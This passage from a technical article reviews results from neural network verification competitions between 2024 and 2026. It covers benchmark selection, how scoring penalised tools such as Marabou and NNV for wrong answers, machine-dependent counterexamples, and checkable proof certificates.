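Attention adds another difficulty because it multiplies computed values together and applies softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Like the sigmoid, these operations never become exactly linear, no matter how many times the verifier splits the problem.

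Training can affect how often a verifier runs out of time more than the size of the perturbation does. Ladner and colleagues include an experiment by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen, who trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards provable robustness. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 networks trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255, it ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of images for the standard width and 14.3 per cent for a wider version. On those trained for changes of up to 8/255, it ran out of time on only 1.3 per cent at either width, although the perturbation was four times as large. The 8/255 networks also classified only 57 to 58 per cent of images correctly, compared with 84 to 85 per cent for the 2/255 networks.

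### Results in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN's proofs on the regular track rose from 1,292 in 2024 to 1,493 in 2025 and 1,982 in 2026. The number of instances also grew, so this is no direct measure of progress. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances, or 94 per cent. nnenum, which like Marabou is complete for ReLU networks and ran without a graphics processor, completed 643, 810 and 683 proofs in the same three years. It solved about as many instances as Marabou in 2024 and is perhaps the nearest stand-in for it since, although it could not run many of the newer benchmarks.

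Kaulen's SuperSimple, also entered in 2026, was deliberately simple. It first attacks the network to find a counterexample, then computes bounds with tuned slopes, but it never splits. On a machine without a graphics processor, it found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs. Some of that shortfall comes from benchmarks it could not handle. The rest suggests that proofs depend heavily on branch and bound and on hardware that can run it quickly.

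Marabou's developers and α,β-CROWN's have since worked together on choosing better splits. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, tested a method that tries out several splits before committing to one. For each candidate neuron, the verifier simulates both cases and a further split inside them, then scores the outcome. In Marabou the score depends on how many other neurons the split fixes. If it fixes p neurons in one case and q in the other, the score is

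pq / (p + q + 1)

Fixing 9 neurons in one case and 1 in the other gives about 0.8, while fixing 5 in each gives about 2.3, so splits that help in both cases score higher. Trial splits can also fix neurons permanently. If a neuron is active in both cases, it is active everywhere, and Marabou never has to split on it. Because the trials take a lot of computation, Marabou uses them only near the start of the search, where a bad choice would double the most work.

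The abstract's figure of up to 57 per cent more solved instances comes from Marabou on one set of 235 queries, where it solved 47 instead of 30. Other settings of the method solved between 36 and 47. On NN4Sys, Marabou with its own splitting rule went from 82 to 94 of 120, and one hard query fell from 538 seconds to 66. On fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits, the gains were small or absent. With six layers of 256 neurons, Marabou solved about half of the 500 instances with or without lookahead, given 30 minutes and four processor cores for each. α,β-CROWN gained only two instances across six networks, but was 15 to 24 per cent faster on the proofs that needed splitting. Davis and colleagues did not run Marabou on the residual networks, so it is not known whether the new method would prevent its failure there.

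### How the choice of instances affects the results

A solved share of 94 or 42 per cent doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a network picked at random. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed every image that CROWN, the simplest form of α,β-CROWN's bounds, could already verify. Marabou's DeepPoly bounds resemble CROWN's, so it might have proved some of the removed instances. Its result of zero means that it proved none of the remaining, harder instances within 100 seconds. For the transformers, the proposers removed images that were easy to verify and images for which an attack could find a counterexample.

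Other choices make the benchmarks easier than verification in practice. The proposers of the ViT benchmark shrank the transformers, and the proposers of an object-detection benchmark replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. Kaulen did not select images by difficulty in his experiment. Of the images that his six networks classified correctly, α,β-CROWN left about 8 per cent undecided after 1,000 seconds, but he had trained those networks to be verifiable.

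Comparisons between years are also weak, because the instances change. In the 2024 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 149 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 100 seconds. Davis and colleagues gave it 360 seconds and a stronger graphics processor, but it solved only 112 of 200. They report 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters for their CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks, far above the competition's figures, so benchmarks with the same name may use different networks.

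A more pointed objection is that the winning team, α,β-CROWN, proposed some of the benchmarks. It proposed CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and, with researchers at Northeastern University, NN4Sys. Marabou scored lower on these three than on any other 2024 benchmark except safeNLP. Without these three, α,β-CROWN would have had 900 points, PyRAT 866, Marabou 694 and nnenum 561. The order of the four would stay the same, but α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT would shrink from 199 points to 34. In 2026 the α,β-CROWN team contributed to seven of the 24 regular benchmarks.

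In the competition's defence, each regular benchmark needed votes from at least half of the teams, and Marabou's team chose to enter all three of these. The networks, instances and results are public, so rivals can examine any benchmark they suspect is slanted. The CROWN filter also removed points that α,β-CROWN would have won easily. Still, a team naturally proposes problems it has been working on, which gives it a head start even when the files are public.

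### Comparison with language models

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the transformers in the ViT benchmark. Larger models have followed. Because parameter count predicts difficulty so poorly, these ratios don't show how much harder a proof about a language model would be. But α,β-CROWN failed on more than half of the ViT instances, which involve transformers with two or three layers and one fixed image at a time, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers.

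Language also has no obvious equivalent of a small change to every pixel. Someone would first have to define which texts count as allowed inputs, and a convenient definition can fit the sentences people write only loosely, as safeNLP's boxes do.

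## Wrong answers and how the competition detects them

UNSAT is usually the answer users want to rely on, but the competition can check it least. The competition can test a SAT answer by running the network once, but it can refute an UNSAT answer only if a competing tool finds a valid counterexample.

In 2024, some tools submitted counterexample files that left out the network's output, which was supposed to be listed with the input, or gave values that differed from those of onnxruntime, the program the organizers use to run networks. The rules were ambiguous about such cases. Brix and colleagues explain that the organizers ignored the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

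The label UNSAT in the results therefore means only that nobody submitted a valid counterexample. Four instances of the 2024 CORA benchmark carry that label although no tool proved them UNSAT. The verifier CORA answered SAT on all four, but its counterexamples failed the check, and no other tool gave an answer. CORA had a format problem that year, so some of those counterexamples may have been genuine. It also answered SAT on two other instances that at least four tools proved UNSAT, and the format problem can't explain those two answers.

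Many proofs also come from only one tool. On NN4Sys in 2024, α,β-CROWN completed 141 proofs that no other tool matched, so no second result supports them. Nobody has shown any of these proofs to be wrong, but a reader could not tell a false one from a correct one in the table.

### Marabou's 403 penalties

Marabou had 403 results in 2024 that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, more than any other tool. NeuralSAT had 281, CORA 101 and nnenum 2. The other four tools had none. All but one of Marabou's penalties came from safeNLP, the text-classification benchmark, where its points add up as follows:

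```
675 correct answers × 10 =   6,750
402 penalties × 150      =  60,300
total                    = −53,550
```

This gave a benchmark score of 0, the lowest possible. The first 45 penalties cancelled all 6,750 points, so the other 357 had no effect. If the organizers had counted the 402 answers as "unknown", Marabou would have scored 62.5 on safeNLP and about 813 overall. It would still have placed third, well behind PyRAT, which scored 1000.8.

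The remaining penalty came from an ACAS Xu instance on which α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both found valid counterexamples. It lowered Marabou's score on that benchmark from 96.2 to 88.2. The number of penalties is a poor guide to how much a tool lost. One error lowered nnenum's score by 25 points on LinearizeNN, which has 60 instances, and by 1.4 points on safeNLP, which has 1,080.

The count is also a poor guide to how dangerous the errors were, because it mixes false proofs with failed counterexamples. A user can detect a bad counterexample within a second by running the network on it, but gets no such warning of a false proof.

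The results for individual instances only partly separate the two kinds of error. About 120 of the 402 penalties fall on instances that α,β-CROWN proved. An UNSAT answer would have earned points there, so Marabou must have answered SAT without a valid counterexample. The other 280 or so fall on instances that have a valid counterexample, where Marabou either claimed a false proof or answered SAT without providing a valid counterexample. The published table marks both errors with the same red cross, so the number of false proofs could be anywhere from zero to about 280.

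The instances were not especially hard, since α,β-CROWN took less than 7.2 seconds on about half of the 120, including 7.0 seconds of start-up time. Outside safeNLP, Marabou had one penalty and 719 correct answers on the regular track. This looks more like a fault in how Marabou read these instances or wrote its answers than a weakness in its search, and the same fault may account for many of the other 280. That is a guess, since Brix and colleagues don't name a cause.

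### The fault on vision transformers

The α,β-CROWN team discovered that a separate fault made the competition version of Marabou produce false proofs on the vision transformers in the ViT benchmark. For these networks, Marabou computes DeepPoly-style bounds and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. Gurobi could return "infeasible", meaning that no values satisfy the conditions, on problems where the teams expected counterexamples.

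When the optimizer returns "infeasible", Marabou reports UNSAT. A numerical optimizer rounds numbers and accepts small violations of its constraints, so its "infeasible" is strong evidence in ordinary use but not a proof. The published description doesn't establish whether rounding caused the fault or Marabou encoded the question wrongly. Marabou's developers were still working on the fault when the report came out in December 2024.

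Marabou lost no points for the fault because it had not entered the extended track, which contained the ViT benchmark. Entering might not have exposed the fault either, because the benchmark's proposers had removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample. They warned that the benchmark might therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that answered UNSAT on every instance could have scored 100 on the benchmark, as long as nobody found a counterexample that the attack had missed.

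### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

In 2025 the organizers found that the check on SAT answers was less reliable than it had seemed. Wu (2025) told the teams in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated the property on one kind of hardware and satisfied it on another.

This can happen because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit number format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. A network computes many long sums, which graphics processors and ordinary processors split differently.

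The differences are usually tiny, but many counterexamples lie close to the limit. A search may stop at the first violation it finds, however small, and solvers for linear programs tend to return points exactly on a boundary. For example, Marabou's search found the counterexample x = 0.25 for the modified toy network, where the output had to reach 0.25 and did so exactly. In a large network, rounding could push such an output to either side of the limit.

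The organizers computed two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed by at most 0.000001. Either choice can penalize a tool that did nothing wrong. Suppose a property requires the output to stay below 0.25. With no tolerance, a tool can lose 150 points for submitting an input whose output is 0.25 on its own machine but 0.24999999 on the organizers' machine. With the tolerance, a tool can lose 150 points for a correct proof. If the network's true maximum is 0.2499999, the property holds, but the organizers would accept the input that reaches this maximum as a counterexample if a competitor submitted it.

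According to Kaulen and colleagues, the choice changes the ranking only by swapping NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place. The stricter 2026 check removes the second danger by not using such near misses against other tools.

Rounding also affects proofs, where it is harder to notice. A verifier that computes bounds in rounded arithmetic can get an upper bound slightly below the true maximum. PyRAT's developers state that it maintains floating-point soundness, meaning that its bounds allow for rounding errors. α,β-CROWN's description lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but includes no such guarantee. Rounding hardly matters when a property holds by a comfortable margin, but the proof may be unreliable when the margin is only a millionth.

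### A clash over CIFAR-100

The 2025 results contain contradictory answers that rounding alone probably can't explain. In the CIFAR-100 table computed without tolerance, Kaulen and colleagues credit NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, but the benchmark has only 200 instances. Since 190 + 29 = 219, the two tools must have given opposite answers on at least 19 instances, and at most one tool can be right on each.

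NNV's description offers a likely explanation. The tool normally computes a region that contains every possible output, but for 2025 its developers added a method based on conformal prediction, which they say scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The simplest such method draws random inputs from the allowed range and records how close each comes to breaking the property. After 999 draws, the chance that a new random input comes closer than all of them is at most 1 in 1,000.

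That statement is about a random input, whereas UNSAT is about every input. Suppose a counterexample exists only where 100 particular pixels all lie in the brighter half of their allowed range. A random draw hits that region about once in 10³⁰ tries, so sampling would almost certainly miss it, but an attack that follows the network's gradients might find it in a few steps. NNV's probabilistic claim and α,β-CROWN's counterexample could then both be correct, but UNSAT would still be the wrong answer.

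NNV probably used this method on CIFAR-100, judging by its earlier results, but the descriptions don't establish that it did. In 2024 NNV entered the benchmark and solved none of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the best tool, proved 117. Going from 0 to 190 in one year would be remarkable for the older method, even with a new draw of images.

The organizers' ruling on such a clash can greatly change the score. NNV earns 1,900 points if all 190 proofs are accepted, but ends up with 1,710 − 2,850 = −1,140 if 19 of them are judged false. Unpenalized false proofs also hurt competitors, because scores are relative to the best tool. α,β-CROWN's 149 correct answers on CIFAR-100 in 2024 gave it a score of 100, but would have given it 78 if a rival had been credited with 190.

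### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing the tools' answers can't reveal an error that all the tools share, or an error on an instance that only one tool can answer. Instances whose answers the organizers know beforehand can reveal such errors. The 2025 competition included two benchmarks of this kind, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU.

SoundnessBench comes from Xingjian Zhou and colleagues, including Zhouxing Shi and Huan Zhang, who have both helped lead the α,β-CROWN team. They plant counterexamples by training each network to misclassify a chosen input inside the allowed range and to resist the usual attacks everywhere else, so that a search is unlikely to find the planted input. A verifier that returns UNSAT on such an instance is wrong, even if no competitor finds the counterexample. The ViT benchmark lacked this check because its filter removed the instances that could have exposed a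 false proof. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in existing verifiers when they tested them on SoundnessBench.

A planted counterexample can only catch a tool that wrongly claims a property holds. A tool that can't handle the network and gives up gets 0 points, the same as one that searches carefully and finds nothing, so a tool with no wrong answers may simply have given few answers. A leading verifier's developers also built the test, so they have more practice with it than their rivals.

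The SAT ReLU benchmark covers both answers, sat and unsat. Its networks encode logical formulas, and ordinary SAT solvers, which have been tested for decades, can quickly determine whether formulas with 100 variables are satisfiable. The correct answer can therefore be found without a neural network verifier.

The translation from the first section also leaves little room for disputes about rounding. A counterexample needs a first output of 1, which indicates that every clause holds, and a second output of 0, which indicates that every input is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the check tolerates an error of t in each output, and the formula has no solution. The second output is the sum of the inputs' distances from the nearer of 0 and 1, so those distances add up to at most t. Rounding each input to the nearer value leaves at least one clause false. Before rounding, the three parts of that clause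 add up to at most t, so its neuron is at least 1 − t and the first output is at most t, but it must be at least 1 − t to pass. With t = 0.000001, the first output is far below the required value, so a tolerance of this size cannot make a false counterexample pass.

These benchmarks test a verifier on networks built for the purpose, so they can miss a fault that appears only with an unusual layer or file, as may have happened to Marabou on safeNLP.

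### Proofs that another program can check

A more general remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a second, much simpler program can check. In a 2022 paper, Omri Isac and colleagues, including Barrett and Katz, added this ability to Marabou. It relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem that if no values satisfy a set of linear conditions, the conditions can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added together to give an obvious contradiction. The list of these numbers serves as the proof certificate.

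The original toy network, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), shows what a certificate contains. The verifier has to rule out an output of 0.25 or more. In the case a1 ≥ 0, a2 is also at least 0, and both neurons pass their inputs through unchanged:

| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| out = y1 − y2 | 1 |
| y1 = a1 | 1 |
| y2 = a2 | −1 |
| a1 = x | 1 |
| a2 = x | −1 |

Adding the conditions with these multipliers cancels the other variables and leaves out = 0, which contradicts out ≥ 0.25. If a1 is at most 0, both neurons are 0, and adding the conditions out = y1 − y2, y1 = 0 and y2 = 0 with multipliers 1, 1 and −1 gives the same contradiction.

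The checker must confirm that the two cases cover all possibilities, that each derived fact (here, the sign of a2) follows from earlier ones, and that each sum gives a contradiction. This takes only additions, multiplications and comparisons, which it can do with exact fractions. Marabou can use rounded arithmetic to find the multipliers, because the checker will reject any that rounding has made invalid.

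Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time. But those networks have only 300 ReLUs each. A certificate needs an entry for every case the search ruled out, so it grows with the number of splits and can become very long for a hard question.

The method works for ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions, but multipliers alone can't certify a result about softmax or products of variables. The ViT fault arose in a network with these operations, so the 2022 method would not have caught it. A certificate also covers only the query that the verifier encoded. If Marabou misread a network file, it could produce a valid proof about a different network, and the checker would catch the error only if it read the original file itself.

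Verifiers often simplify a large network before analyzing it, but a proof about the simplified version does not by itself prove anything about the original. In 2025 Yizhak Elboher and colleagues, including Katz and Wu, proposed dividing the proof in two. An existing proof-producing verifier shows that the simplified network has the property, and a second proof shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. The researchers describe this as preliminary work.

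NeuralSAT uses a related approach. It records the tree of cases it split the question into, and a separate checker confirms that the tree is complete and solves each final case again. Solving the cases again takes more computation than adding up multipliers, but the verifier records less and can use any method to compute its bounds.

The organizers' long-term aim is to require proofs for UNSAT answers. In 2024 Brix and colleagues listed "more rigorous soundness evaluation" among their ideas for future competitions. None of the eight teams, not even Marabou's, mentioned written proofs in its tool description that year, so most of them would probably have lost their points for UNSAT answers if proofs had been required immediately.
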